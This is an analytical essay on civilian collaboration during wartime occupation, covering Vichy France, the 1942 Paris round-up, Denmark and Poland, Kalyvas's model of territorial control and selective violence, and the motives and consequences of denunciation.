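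Towns whose men fought at Verdun after Pétain had left the command show no such increase, and neither do towns whose regiments served under him only at other times, so the effect seems to depend on having served under him in that battle. Cagé and colleagues suggest that veterans who shared Pétain's fame made his politics respectable at home, and that they had more to lose than other people if France came to see him as a traitor. The voting record fits this explanation, since these veterans' towns turned away from the Communists in 1924 and moved towards the right in 1932 and 1936, before the occupation.

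The experiment is clever, but it has limits. Paillole's file is an unverified list of suspects. Some of the names come from party records that his agents captured, and only 1,550 of the suspects listed are businessmen. The file also records where the suspects came from, but not whether they had fought at Verdun or knew anyone who had.

The effect is also small. The file averages fewer than three names per municipality, so a 7 percent increase means about one extra suspect for every five municipalities. Even this figure is approximate, because many villages have no names and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so Cagé and colleagues added one to every count before calculating the rates. The added one matters a good deal in villages with one name or none, although their main result accounts for population.

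More important for the history of Vichy, the study cannot measure Pétain's effect on the country as a whole, because it compares towns that all lived under his government. Most of the people in the file had joined an organization, so the study provides little evidence about the prefects, clerks and policemen who simply went on obeying a government that looked lawful.

### The Paris round-up

In June 1942 Adolf Eichmann, the Berlin official who organised the deportations, planned to take 40,000 Jews from France. The Germans had 7,400 policemen there, who were also fighting the resistance, and these were too few to find and arrest so many people quickly. France had about 100,000 policemen of its own, 30,000 of them in the Paris region.

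In early July, Karl Oberg, the new head of the SS and police in France, offered the French police more autonomy in the occupied zone if they helped with the deportations. Vichy badly wanted its authority recognised in Paris, and under this offer it could exercise that authority only by making the arrests itself. Pétain, his head of government Pierre Laval and the police chief René Bousquet agreed, on condition that the arrests covered only foreign and stateless Jews. They also extended the agreement to the unoccupied zone.

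On 16 and 17 July French policemen arrested almost 13,000 people in and around Paris. They worked from names and addresses that French officials had collected when they registered the Jews in 1940 and 1941. The police had cards for about 27,000 people, but many escaped because rumours had spread and some policemen had warned families in time. The police took many of those they caught to the Vélodrome d'Hiver, a cycling stadium. Despite the agreement, the prisoners included children who were French citizens. According to a telegram of 6 July from the SS officer in charge of Jewish affairs in Paris, Laval himself had proposed that children under sixteen from the unoccupied zone should go with their parents. In August the French authorities handed over more than 10,000 people from that zone, where there were no German troops to seize them.

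### Whether Vichy shielded the French

At his trial in 1945, Pétain claimed that he had protected the French at home while de Gaulle fought on from abroad. Robert Aron made the most influential case for this defence in *Histoire de Vichy* (1954), which treated Pétain as playing for time and put most of the blame on Laval.

Paxton replied in *Vichy France*, drawing largely on captured German records, that Vichy had sought a partnership Hitler did not much want and had often offered more than Germany asked. The strongest evidence is Vichy's treatment of the Jews. Vichy passed its first anti-Jewish statute in October 1940 on its own initiative, and Paxton dates German pressure to join in the Final Solution only from 1942, as Cagé and colleagues note. He also argued that Vichy had failed to shield the French, who ate no better than peoples without such a government. His claim about Vichy's eagerness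 doesn't hold for everything. Vichy never declared war on Britain, for instance, and its sailors sank the fleet at Toulon in November 1942 to keep it out of German hands.

Most historians have accepted Paxton's account, and in 1995 President Jacques Chirac acknowledged that the French state had assisted in the deportations. The debate then narrowed to the survival of French Jews. In *Vichy et la Shoah* (2012), Alain Michel argued that Vichy had saved most Jewish citizens by handing over foreign Jews, and the journalist Éric Zemmour brought the claim to a mass audience two years later. The historian Laurent Joly has since replied that Vichy was pursuing sovereignty and its own antisemitic programme rather than trying to save Jews.

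The figures offer some support for Vichy's defenders. About a quarter of the Jews in France died, compared with up to three-quarters in the Netherlands. By Serge Klarsfeld's count, the Germans deported around 76,000 Jews from France, about a third of them French citizens. Citizens and foreigners were roughly equal in number before the war, so a foreigner was about twice as likely to be deported. In August 1943 Laval also refused to sign a law that would have stripped many naturalised Jews of their citizenship.

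But Belgium's Jewish citizens received a similar exemption, even though Belgium had no government of its own to bargain with the Germans. In July 1942 Eggert Reeder, the German head of the military administration there, agreed with Himmler that the country's roughly 4,000 Jewish citizens would stay until further notice, and the exemption lasted about a year. Reeder agreed to it because he wanted to avoid unrest, as the Germans also did in France, and he did not require anyone to hand over 10,000 people from an unoccupied zone in return.

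The events of September 1942 damage the defence even more. Laval and Pétain stopped the large-scale arrests after protests from church leaders in the south and pressure from the United States. According to EHRI, the German police chiefs gave way because they needed public order and French industry, and Himmler backed them. Thirty trains that Berlin had made available for October went unused. Defenders of Vichy can fairly reply that only a government could have refused so effectively, since Dutch church protests in the same months did nothing to slow the trains. But the Germans had depended just as heavily on the French police in July, when Vichy used them to arrest people it had some power to protect.

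### Denmark

Denmark is the best case for the bargain. Germany invaded on 9 April 1940 but left the king, parliament, courts and army in place, and dealt with the government through diplomats. *Die Besatzungssysteme der Achsenmächte* describes the arrangement as a kind of visiting card for the neutral states. According to the National Museum of Denmark, the main parties hoped to keep as much self-government as they could and to protect the country from harsh German measures and the Danish Nazis.

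EHRI's *Danish Reports*, an introduction to the diplomatic records, describes how the Danish government gradually made concessions it had considered unacceptable in April 1940. In June 1941 Danish police interned several hundred Communists, and parliament then banned the party, in breach of the constitution. That November Denmark signed the Anti-Comintern Pact, Germany's alliance against Communism. Even so, the government allowed no measures against the country's roughly 7,500 Jews.

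Denmark's bargain with Germany broke down in August 1943, after a summer of strikes and sabotage. On 28 August the Germans demanded martial law, a ban on strikes and the death penalty for sabotage. The Danish government refused and ceased to function the next day, when the German army took over executive power. But the permanent secretaries ran the country for the rest of the war and continued to cooperate with the Germans.

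Best, the German plenipotentiary in Denmark since November 1942, proposed deporting the Jews within two weeks of the government's fall. A German diplomat leaked the plan, and Danes ferried more than 7,000 people to Sweden. The Germans caught fewer than 500. Cooperation had probably protected the Jews for three years, but when it ended, far fewer died than would have in Amsterdam, because neutral Sweden was a short boat trip away. The interned Communists, however, were already being held by Danish police in a camp at Horserød, and when the Germans took it over, they sent about 150 of them to the concentration camp at Stutthof.

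### Poland

Germany never offered Polish politicians such a bargain. Władysław Studnicki, a writer who had argued for an alliance with Germany before the war, proposed early in the occupation that a Polish army fight beside the Germans against the Soviet Union, but they detained him.

Germany wanted Poland's land and did not plan to keep a Polish state or a Polish educated class. There was therefore no ministry in Warsaw from which someone could try to moderate German policy. In November 1939 the SS invited academics and staff in Kraków to a lecture and arrested more than 180 of them. *Europe Under Occupation* describes a secret report in which Himmler proposed that non-German children in the east should have four years of school and learn to count to 500 at most.

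The Germans still needed Poles to collect the harvest and keep order in the villages, so they gave instructions directly to the mayors and policemen they had kept on. These men had no government of their own to negotiate limits for them or tell them when to stop, and a mayor who refused an order risked much worse than dismissal.

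## How territorial control produces collaboration

Kalyvas hypothesizes that the more control an armed side has in an area, the more civilians there will collaborate with it and the fewer will help its rival. In his view, whether people help an occupier depends mainly on which side controls the place where they live, and less on their preferences from before the war, especially as the war goes on.

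He developed the theory for irregular civil wars, in which lightly armed rebels hide from a regular army among civilians. *Does Warfare Matter* (2017) distinguishes these from conventional civil wars such as Libya's in 2011, which have pitched battles and clear front lines, and from wars in which both sides are poorly equipped. In occupied countries, such as Greece under the Germans or the Philippines under the Japanese, the occupier takes the government's place in the theory.

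### Five zones of control

A side controls a place to the extent that it can move, govern and punish there while keeping its rival out. One practical test is whether its soldiers and officials can move safely by day and night. Kalyvas divides a country at war into five zones. The government fully controls zone 1 and dominates zone 2, which rebels can still enter. The two sides are equally strong in zone 3. The rebels dominate zone 4 and fully control zone 5.

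Few armies can put a whole country in zone 1. General Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, said that stationing troops permanently in every district would have taken "literally millions of men".

Suppose a farmer prefers the rebels. Helping them is worth 10 to him, and helping the government is worth only 2, perhaps because it brings him a permit. If either side catches him helping the other, it will kill him, a loss of 100. In Kalyvas's notation, a person will not help a side if *pu* > (1 − *p*)*i*, where *p* is the chance that its rival catches him, *u* is his loss if caught and *i* is his gain if not. Here, the farmer gains by helping the rebels only if the government's chance of catching him is below 1 in 11.

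The table uses invented chances for each zone.

| Zone | Government catches a rebel helper | Rebels catch a government helper | Farmer's expected gain from helping the rebels | Farmer's expected gain from helping the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Full government control | 50% | 0% | −45.0 | +2.0 |
| 2. Government dominates | 20% | 1% | −12.0 | +1.0 |
| 3. Parity | 5% | 5% | +4.5 | −3.1 |
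| 4. Rebels dominate | 1% | 20% | +8.9 | −18.4 |
| 5. Full rebel control | 0% | 50% | +10.0 | −49.0 |

The farmer does best to help the government in zones 1 and 2 and the rebels in zones 3 to 5. A neighbour with the opposite preferences would help the government in zones 1 to 3 and the rebels in zones 4 and 5. The two men therefore behave differently only in zone 3, where the two sides have equal control, and their behaviour in the other four zones would not show which side either man preferred.

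A strong enough conviction can outweigh the danger. The farmer would help the rebels where the government dominates only if he valued doing so at more than about 26. Under full government control, he would have to value it at more than 104, which is more than he values his life. Kalyvas therefore expects only martyrs to help the rival side under full control, and a few highly committed people to do so where one side dominates without full control.

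The farmer's help for the government in zone 2 is also precarious. If the rebels could catch 3 percent of the government's helpers there instead of 1 percent, he would do best to help neither side.

### Why people follow control

Fear of punishment is the simplest reason to collaborate with whoever is in control, but *A Theory of Irregular War II*, the next chapter of Kalyvas's book, describes several others. One is protection from the rival side. In the South Vietnamese province of Long An, many more people joined Vietcong organisations in 1960, once the Vietcong had got rid of the government's local informants and members no longer risked exposure.

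When one side has ruled a place for years, its control can also keep young men from seriously thinking of joining another. The journalist Kevin Toolis repeatedly asked a family in Coalisland, Northern Ireland, why their son Tony had joined the IRA, and they struggled to answer because the reason seemed so obvious. Once a son has joined, his parents have their own reason to help his side.

People also prefer to back the side they expect to win, and they often judge this by who holds their own district. In 1965–66, government officials could no longer enter many hamlets in one South Vietnamese province. A peasant said that the Vietcong did not need threats there because people were nearly certain that the Communists would win. The Italian writer Beppe Fenoglio, in a partly autobiographical novel, describes mountain peasants who fed the partisans cheerfully while victory seemed near. After the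 partisans' defeat at Alba, the peasants kept helping, but in silence and then with complaints.

The side that controls an area can hand out benefits and keep watch on people there. The Vietcong carried out land reform where they ruled, not necessarily where landlords had exploited peasants most. Peasants near main roads and army posts paid much higher rents than those in Vietcong areas. An administration can also register villagers and notice strangers. In occupied China, the Japanese could detect resistance groups early only in areas that the Communists regarded as enemy-held or as weak guerrilla territory.

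A rival force sometimes pushes civilians closer to the side that controls their area. On the Philippine island of Leyte, guerrillas assumed that the people of Tacloban were pro-Japanese because their town had a Japanese garrison, and some threatened to kill any they caught. The townspeople came to fear the guerrillas, which gave them a reason to prefer the garrison.

### Evidence from villages and towns

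In the early 1900s, Greek and Bulgarian bands competed for the villages of Macedonia, and a village could switch between "Greek" and "Bulgarian" each time a different band visited. One village kept welcoming both sides, and a Greek fighter remarked that its people behaved "in a political manner".

A 2001 study by Antoniou, cited by Kalyvas, examined an area of northern Greece under the German occupation. Distance from the town where the occupying army had its main base almost perfectly predicted how many men from each village joined the Communist-led resistance in 1942–44, with more joining from villages farther away. The Communist vote of 1936 was a poor predictor, and pre-war politics seemed to matter only between villages at similar distances. Distance is not a pure measure of control, however, because remote villages may also have been poorer or closer to good hiding places.

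British reports on the Greek Civil War show people changing their behaviour when control changed. In June 1947 the reports described the population of the Peloponnese as essentially anti-Communist but losing confidence in the government and ready to give in to the rebels for lack of anything better. In February 1949 the British military attaché found that people in areas the army had just retaken were surly for the first few days. Once they realised the soldiers meant to stay this time, they began to cooperate, especially by giving information. British officials wanted the government to win and may have exaggerated how anti-Communist the villagers were, but this would not explain why people waited a few days before giving information.

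Kalyvas calls much of this evidence anecdotal. His book draws on a bibliography of 46 conflicts, from the Peloponnesian War to Afghanistan, according to Nicholas Barnes's review, *The Enduring Influence of The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2023). That range makes it unlikely that the pattern is limited to one country or period, but it doesn't show how many villages that behaved differently were left out of the book.

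### Whether collaboration creates control

A side may control a place because the people there already support it. The historian Vladimir Brovkin argued that, in the Russian Civil War, an army of 100,000 could not have taken a territory of 40 million people in three months unless everyone resented the previous administration.

Kalyvas accepts that control and collaboration reinforce each other. He rejects only the idea that control comes entirely from collaboration and never produces it. In his view, pre-war preferences and military strength together determine who controls a place at first, and control then increasingly shapes collaboration.

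He separates cause from effect with a sequence of events. Rebels take a village through force, popular support, or both, and more villagers then help them. Later the army drives the rebels out by purely military means. The villagers now help the army, although they may still prefer the rebels. If the army stays long enough, the villagers' preferences may also change.

The most useful evidence that territorial control produces collaboration comes from places where control changed for reasons that had little to do with what people wanted, such as Nicaragua. In the 1970s, many mountain communities there supported the Sandinista guerrillas against the Somoza dictatorship, whose forces held the towns. After the Sandinistas took power and held the towns themselves, many of the same communities supported the contra rebels against them. The Sandinistas' policies had given people reasons to turn against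 them, but the townspeople collaborated with whichever government was in control.

When the Spanish Civil War began in 1936, chance often decided which side's zone a town was in. One divided northern town was in the Nationalist zone. It lost its Republican leaders within days, and the Nationalists drafted its young men whatever their families' politics. The number of people there who did not fulfil their Easter duties as Catholics fell from 302 in 1936 to 58 in 1937. Fear probably explains most of that fall, but the anthropologist Carmelo Lisón-Tolosana found that the next generation was united and Nationalist.

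South Vietnam's refugees provide even stronger evidence. The government and its American allies forcibly moved peasants out of Vietcong areas and into camps on government territory. Surveys showed that the removal turned many of them into Vietcong sympathisers, and some Vietcong organisers moved into the camps with them. Yet most refugees cooperated with the authorities, the camps never became a security problem, and the Vietcong sometimes bombed them. The refugees' opinions and behaviour moved in opposite directions, so their opinions can't explain their cooperation. Control may not have been the only reason they cooperated, since people in camps also depend on the authorities for food.

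Local people can still influence who gains control. A chief in northern Mozambique who resented the government's policies welcomed the RENAMO rebels before they could protect him, although RENAMO had also chosen his area for its thick forest and caves. In *Rebel Territorial Control and Civilian Collective Action in Civil War*, Rubin (2019) studies villages in the Philippines and argues that their capacity for collective action also affects who controls them.

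### Tests in Vietnam, Colombia and Palestine

Killings are easier to count than collaboration, so most statistical tests of the theory examine violence. The theory predicts that a side will kill selectively mainly where it has dominant but incomplete control, because enemies remain there and the inhabitants feel safe enough to inform on them. Where a side has full control, few enemies remain, and where the two sides have equal control, people are too afraid of revenge to inform.

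During the Vietnam War, the American military graded the security of South Vietnamese hamlets in its Hamlet Evaluation System. Kalyvas (2012), in *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War*, reports that an analysis of these data supported the theory. Selective killings by the Vietcong were much more common in hamlets they dominated but did not fully control than in hamlets that were fully under their control, evenly contested or under the government. The Americans and their allies bombed and shelled most heavily where the Vietcong had full control. The test is indirect because it shows who died, not who collaborated. The grades may also have depended partly on the killings, since an assassination could make a hamlet look less secure.

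Other studies found that one side could get information in places where the theory predicts it would struggle to. Gonzalo Vargas studied the Colombian city of Barrancabermeja, where paramilitaries took neighbourhoods from left-wing guerrillas after 1996. The violence became more selective over time, as the theory predicts. But the paramilitaries also identified individual targets in neighbourhoods that the guerrillas still mostly controlled, because they learned more from guerrilla defectors than from residents. Some of their killings were unrelated to collaboration and served to protect a trade in stolen petrol or enforce rules of conduct.

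Ravi Bhavnani and two colleagues found something similar in the West Bank and Gaza, where Israel was more likely to use selective violence in areas that Palestinian factions largely controlled. They attribute this to Israel's much greater power and better intelligence. Rex Douglass reexamined the Vietnamese case and found that the government obtained information even in contested and Vietcong areas. Communities that supplied more information suffered more selective violence but less indiscriminate violence. He suggests that a credible threat of random attack may push people to inform.

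These findings matter for occupations because an occupier is often far stronger than those who resist it. A strong enough side seems able to get some of the collaboration it needs without first controlling the territory.

Zhukov (2013) disputes the link between partial control and selective violence on theoretical grounds. In his model, civilians may side with the more violent party or against it. When the armed sides can't see which choice civilians have made, the pattern of violence depends on the local balance of power. In another version of the model, a government with only local resources must outdo the rebels in selective violence to win, but a government supplied from outside can win without doing so. An occupier supplied from home may therefore need civilians' help less than a local government would.

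Researchers also lack detailed maps of which side controlled which areas. *Territorial control in civil wars* proposes estimating control from the rebels' tactics, on the assumption that rebels use terrorism less where they control territory. This could provide estimates for many countries, but researchers could not use them to show that control affects those tactics, because the estimates already assume it does.

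### Control as a bargain

Armed groups sometimes share a village deliberately. At Binh Nghia in South Vietnam, the government's militia ruled by day and the Vietcong collected taxes at night, and each side showed some restraint because the other could retaliate. *Fearon–Kalyvas Model* (Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa, 2025) combines Kalyvas's theory with the political scientist James Fearon's work on why states and rebels fight when they could reach a deal.

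In a simplified version of Kalyvas's argument, a group's control runs from 0 to 1 and equals the chance that it correctly identifies someone who is helping its rival. A civilian gains *r* if he helps the rival and survives, and loses 1 if he is killed, so he stops helping once control rises above *r*/(1 + *r*). The group loses *s* when someone helps the rival. If it kills the wrong person, it still loses *s*, plus a further *c*, so it kills suspects only when control is above *c*/(*s* + *c*).

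If *r* is 0.5, *s* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.2, killings occur when control is between 0.2 and about 0.33. Below that range, the group would kill the wrong people too often, and above it, civilians have stopped helping the rival.

In the full model, the group also chooses how much control to have. It fights for complete control if battle is more effective, but if violence against civilians works better, it accepts partial control, letting its rival keep some influence and killing civilians who help the rival. Partial control is therefore more common where violence against civilians already works well, so a statistical study that treats control as given will exaggerate how much of the violence partial control causes. Kikuta and colleagues apply this criticism to Kalyvas's own regressions. The same problem could affect studies of collaboration if an army takes full control mainly where it expects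 people to cooperate.

Barnes cites related work showing that states and armed groups often cooperate even during war. He also notes that Kalyvas has since relaxed his assumption that only two sides compete.

### Punishment and old rivalries

*Popular Support, Violence, and Territorial Control in Civil War* (Rueda 2017) models civilians who differ in how much they value siding with an armed group and who don't know what their neighbours will do. In the model, they cooperate fully with a group only if it has military power and they expect to be punished for helping its enemy. Suppose the government fills a farmer's village with soldiers but never catches anyone who helps the rebels. If helping the rebels is worth 10 to him and helping the government only 2, he still has more reason to help the rebels.

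This is more a warning about how to measure control than a refutation of Kalyvas. His definition includes the ability to punish, but many studies have to infer control from the presence of troops. Rueda also finds that indiscriminate reprisals reduce cooperation, and that communities where decisions are highly centralised should support only one side and suffer less violence. The Spanish village of Valdemora fits only part of this, because early in the civil war its mayor collected equal amounts of food from every family and sent it to the troops of both sides.

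Control explains even less in a conventional civil war, because each side fully controls the towns behind its own front line. The political scientist Laia Balcells, in her book on the Spanish Civil War, *Rivalry and Revenge* (2017), found more killings of civilians in places where left and right had been evenly matched in pre-war elections, and later killings that avenged earlier ones. In her account, local people helped the armed groups choose their victims. Control could determine which side they helped, but old rivalries affected how willing they were to help.

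### Occupation without an armed rival

In 1941 no armed group competed with the Germans for control of Danish or Dutch villages. Both countries were entirely in zone 1, where the theory predicts that almost everybody will comply and that the ruler will need to kill few people to maintain compliance. Compliance of this kind is weak evidence of consent. In the 1970s and 1980s the governments of Mozambique and Tanzania moved peasants into new villages that the peasants hated. Thousands of Mozambicans joined the rebel group RENAMO once it could keep the army out, but Tanzania had no armed rebels to join, and no insurgency followed.

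The theory has more trouble explaining why people under the same degree of control behaved differently. It can't explain why one policeman warned a Jewish family and another arrested them. The German army controlled Denmark in October 1943, yet thousands of Danes helped Jews escape. Many of the helpers probably ran only a small risk, because the Germans had too few police to catch them, but self-interest alone would not have led them to help.

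An occupier without a rival can also use terror more successfully. Kalyvas expects random killing to fail in a civil war because it drives people to the other side, but that requires another side that can take them in. Greek psychiatrists who studied Athens under the Germans found that daily expectation of an unknown misfortune had paralysed most people. In Poland the underground controlled little territory but still offered an alternative, and joining it could make a person safer. Its members often had better identity papers than other Poles, and the organisation could find them new homes or bribe officials to release them.

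Expectations about the wider war are harder to fit into Kalyvas's theory. For simplicity, he assumes that people believe local control is stable and pay little attention to the future. This is reasonable for a cut-off Greek district in 1944, where an observer wrote that people had no idea what was happening even in the next district. But a Dutch clerk with a hidden radio could learn of the German defeat at Stalingrad and have reason to doubt that German control would last, even while the same garrison remained in his town.

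Suppose a job with the occupier is worth 5 to this clerk, and he will lose 30 by going to prison if Germany is defeated. He should take the job only if he thinks the chance of a German defeat is below one in six. News from Russia could change his mind even if control of his street stayed the same.

Immediate danger could still matter more than the likely outcome of the war. In 1943, when Germany was losing, some young Frenchmen joined the Milice to avoid compulsory labour in Germany. Men avoiding this call-up were more likely to join the Milice if they lived in a city, and the Resistance if they lived in the countryside.

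## Informers and denunciation

An occupier can garrison a town without knowing who in it is hiding weapons. An Indian officer in Kashmir told a journalist that very few militants were left, but that the government still needed half a million soldiers because "you don't know who they are". Resisters have the same trouble identifying informers among them. Between 1942 and 1944, the French resistance lost more people through betrayal in its own ranks than through German action, according to a history cited in *A Theory of Irregular War I*.

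Armies get some names from captured papers and torture. A prisoner under torture may name anybody to make it stop. Kalyvas concedes that there is no hard evidence on how often torture works, and that nobody would use it if it always failed. Paid informers are expensive, and in the countryside neighbours soon notice whom an informer meets. Occupiers therefore depend heavily on denunciation, which means giving an authority information that exposes a named person to punishment. An informer usually has a regular and often paid arrangement with the authority, while a denouncer may come forward only once.

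### Why people denounce

In German-occupied Norway, a woman in the village of Telavåg discovered that she had not received her share of the coffee and other goods British agents were bringing in. The Germans learned from her that the agents were using Telavåg as a transit point. The Germans burned the village to the ground and deported all its men.

Kalyvas calls a denunciation political if the denouncer acts mainly out of loyalty to a cause, and malicious if he acts for private reasons. A student who worked for the Vietcong denounced his friends for political reasons, because he had come to see them as the enemy. Malicious denunciations are often false, but they can be true. For example, a wife may have known for years that her husband was a spy and reported him only after she learned of his affair.

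Fear can also lead people to denounce others. In October 1941 German troops burned the villages of Ano Kerdilia and Kato Kerdilia in northern Greece and shot all 207 men there because partisans had killed German soldiers. Men in the surrounding villages then set up watch posts to keep the partisans out, and handed a few over to the Germans. One partisan was hanged after his cousin's husband denounced him. Similar reprisals in 1943–44 did not have this effect, because by then the Greek resistance could protect villagers and punish informers.

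Research on denunciation focuses mainly on private quarrels. Kalyvas argues in *The Ontology of "Political Violence"* that people's actions in a civil war often have more to do with local and private conflicts than with the issue that divides the country. The evidence for this is hard to judge, because denouncers almost never talk. In Greece he met several people who admitted to taking part in violence, but nobody who openly admitted to denouncing anyone. Historians therefore get much of what they know about motives from the victims' relatives and neighbours, who would rather believe that the victim had a spiteful enemy than that he had really been a spy.

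The sociologist Patrick Bergemann avoided some of this difficulty by using the records of institutions that collected denunciations. In *Judge Thy Neighbor* (2019), he compared the Spanish Inquisition, Russia under the early Romanov tsars and Nazi Germany. He found that people denounced others to protect themselves or to gain something when the authorities used threats or rewards, and often out of resentment or grudges when the authorities used neither. In both cases, he found little sign that loyalty to the regime was the main motive. All three regimes ruled their own subjects, so loyalty might count for even less under a foreign army, although an occupier can also attract people who hated the previous government.

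### From accusation to punishment

In June 1944 the Germans came to Ermioni, a town of 2,212 people in southern Greece, and arrested several men whom someone had accused of belonging to EAM, the resistance organisation that had ruled the town since the previous year. An assembly of eighty townspeople met to decide whether to hand over fifteen local men and, to everyone's surprise, voted by secret ballot to give up more than half of them. A smaller committee then went to nearby Kranidi for advice. The committee there had just learned that the Germans had shot six men it had handed over in the same way, and it told the visitors to free all their prisoners, which they did.

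Committees of this kind are useful to an armed group because their members know the people involved. A member of a resistance committee in another Greek village told Kalyvas about a young man who kept accusing his girlfriend's brother of speaking against the organisation. The committee member knew that the brother had interfered in the relationship, and ignored the accusations. Armed groups often let their local agents veto a killing, as Kalyvas (2017) notes in *Esbozo de una teoría de la violencia en medio de la guerra civil*, an earlier outline of his theory. But local agents have enemies of their own, and a distant commander cannot easily tell when they are acting on a grudge.

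Some authorities tried to discourage false accusations. The German army in the Soviet Union imprisoned false accusers and had some of them whipped in front of their whole village. In 1941 Gestapo headquarters in Berlin, worried that people were using denunciation to get rid of their spouses, required a husband who denounced his wife to state under oath whether divorce proceedings had begun.

Armies at war seldom have the time and staff to check each denunciation, so they often judge it by the kind of person accused. Greek partisans, for example, killed a village mayor, probably because a man whose sister he had falsely promised to marry had denounced him. As mayor he was in regular contact with the occupation authorities, which may have made the accusation easier to believe.

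Many people killed as informers were innocent. The historian Peter Hart compared the people the IRA killed as informers in 1916–23 with British intelligence records and found that very few had informed. Most of the real informers escaped suspicion. Yet British intelligence concluded in 1921 that the IRA's campaign against informers was highly effective.

The mistakes did so little damage because informing is secret, and neighbours could not tell whether a dead man had been an informer. If they believed the killers had local sources, they tended to assume that he was one. Algerians were often surprised to hear that the independence movement had executed somebody as a traitor, but concluded that he must have been guilty. A killing can therefore deter people even when the victim was innocent, provided they think the killers chose him for a reason. Killings stop deterring people if a group makes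 too many obvious mistakes.

### Revenge and control

Kalyvas's model of denunciation does not specify motives and focuses on the danger to the denouncer. Suppose two men in a village, Andreas and Vasilis, hate each other. Andreas leans towards the occupier and Vasilis towards the resistance. Andreas would gain if the occupier killed Vasilis, but Vasilis's family would probably guess that Andreas had denounced him and could denounce Andreas to the resistance in return. In a small place, a hood may not hide an informer's identity. When a hooded informer came with the Germans to one Greek village, so many people recognised him that he took the hood off.

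Andreas benefits from denouncing Vasilis only if *x* > *qy*, where *x* is what he gains if the occupier acts on the accusation, *q* is the chance of revenge, and *y* is what he loses if the resistance kills him. Kalyvas sets *x* at 33 and *y* at 100 in an illustration, so Andreas will denounce Vasilis only if the chance of revenge is below about one in three. The chance that the occupier acts on the accusation does not affect this threshold, because if the occupier ignores it, Andreas gains nothing and Vasilis's family has nothing to avenge.

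Few people are willing to kill someone themselves, so the family needs the resistance to do it. The chance of revenge therefore depends on whether the resistance can reach the village, and it rises as the occupier's control weakens.

The occupier gains by killing people who help the resistance, but killing people who don't may drive their relatives to join it. He can rarely verify an accusation, so he judges it by how likely people in the accused person's village are to be helping the resistance. The table applies this reasoning to the five zones of control, using made-up probabilities of revenge.

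| Zone | Chance of revenge on someone who denounces to the occupier | Does Andreas denounce? | Villagers who help the resistance | Expected killings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Full occupier control | 2% | Yes | Almost none | Few |
| 2. Occupier dominates | 20% | Yes | Some | Selective, by the occupier |
| 3. Parity | 50% | No | Many | Few selective killings by either side |
| 4. Resistance dominates | 80% | No | Most | Selective, by the resistance |
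| 5. Full resistance control | 98% | No | Almost all | Few by the resistance |

The occupier can kill selectively only where there are people worth denouncing and others willing to denounce them, which in this table means zone 2. In zone 1 accusations are plentiful because they are safe to make, but nearly all are false. If only one in a hundred of the accused was helping the resistance, an occupier who acted on every accusation would kill 99 people by mistake for each actual helper. The resistance faces the same conditions with the zones reversed, so its selective killings should occur in zone 4.

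In zone 3 both sides have many secret helpers, but Vasilis and Andreas have equal reason to keep quiet. Each would denounce the other only if his own side could protect him, which would take two strong administrations in one village. The most fiercely contested villages should therefore be fairly safe for civilians. In Binh Nghia, which the South Vietnamese militia and the Vietcong shared, the militia's leader threatened to kill ten children from Vietcong families for every one of his men's relatives who died. Most of the people who died there between 1965 and 1967 were fighters.

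An occupier with little or no control over an area has hardly any names of suspects there. If he kills there, he will probably do so indiscriminately, which takes far fewer resources than finding individuals, as Kalyvas (2004) argues in *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War*.

One piece of evidence from Asia fits the model. The historian Ralph Thaxton noted that the Japanese generally killed at the highest rates around capital cities, not in remote villages. An occupier might dominate these areas without being secure there, but they were also the easiest for his soldiers to reach.

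The model assumes that villagers judge the risk of revenge fairly well, but someone whose brother has just died may ignore that risk. The model is also less reliable where control is unstable. If a village keeps changing hands, Andreas may decide never to denounce anyone, or to denounce all his enemies before they denounce him.

### The test in the Argolid

Kalyvas tested these predictions in the Argolid, the part of southern Greece that includes Ermioni. He reconstructed what happened in each village from interviews, secondary sources and a previously unused judicial archive. According to Balcells's (2016) review of *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, the study covers 62 localities at four points between September 1943 and October 1944, for a total of 248 observations. Kalyvas scored each locality's control from 1 to 5 at each point and compared the scores with the selective killings by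 the resistance and by the Germans and their Greek auxiliaries, the Security Battalions.

The occupier's side and the resistance each killed more where they dominated without full control. Farms were similar in size across the region, and the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *The Dynamics of Violence in Civil War* notes that the population was ethnically homogeneous, so neither landholding nor ethnicity is likely to explain the differences between villages. For the same reason, the results may not apply to cities or ethnically divided regions. The sample is also smaller than 248 suggests, because the same 62 places appear four times.

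Kalyvas identified many of the denouncers. They had often quarrelled with their victims before the war over an inheritance, a love affair or a business matter, and some of these quarrels had gone to court. Yet villages with more pre-war lawsuits did not have significantly more killings. Private hatred could determine who was killed in a village, but killings happened only where there was the right degree of control.

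Kalyvas (2012), in *Empirics II*, reports that in some villages the theory predicted killings that never happened, and suggests that people who had once spared each other under pressure kept doing so even when denouncing someone would have been safe. Something similar happened in Ermioni. When the resistance returned, the townspeople asked the men they had freed to intercede for them, and the men prevented reprisals. Other villages had more killings than the theory predicted, perhaps because people wanted revenge, although even vengeful people usually waited until the risk was low.

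The neighbouring villages of Manesi and Gerbesi had intermarried for generations, and both had suffered German reprisals. In August 1944 guerrillas killed five families in Gerbesi, including small children. Neighbours and even relatives of the victims helped plan the killings. The same guerrillas went to Manesi looking for victims but found none.

Balcells raises a more serious problem with the coding. If a village counts as fully controlled because it has no enemies left, it will have few killings by definition. She also points to Spain, where Franco's men killed many people in towns they had just taken and already controlled. They wanted to remove future opponents, and more people volunteered to denounce neighbors than they needed. Kalyvas's model covers only killings meant to stop people from helping the other side now. Kalyvas could answer that a newly captured town is not yet fully controlled,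 but researchers would then need a rule for deciding when it is, and the rule could not depend on the killings.

Like the Vietnamese hamlet data, the test measures killings, not informing. If the theory is right, the two should differ most under full control, where denouncing is safest and the occupier has least use for it. A count of deaths would then greatly understate the number of denouncers in a country such as occupied France.

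### The French letters

The French sent the authorities hundreds of thousands of letters of denunciation during the occupation, according to Laurent Joly, who has studied denunciation in the French archives. Popular accounts often give a figure of three to five million, which spread largely through *La Délation sous l'Occupation* (1983), a book by the journalist André Halimi. Joly found no basis for that figure in the archives.

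Three million letters would be one for every nine French adults, while 300,000 would be one for every 93. Neither figure gives the number of denouncers, since one resentful person could write twenty letters and many people must have gone to the police or an official instead of writing. Some letters have surely disappeared, so no one can produce an exact total. Joly's estimate is much more credible because it starts from surviving files, but even his lower figure is about as large as the combined membership of all the collaborationist movements.

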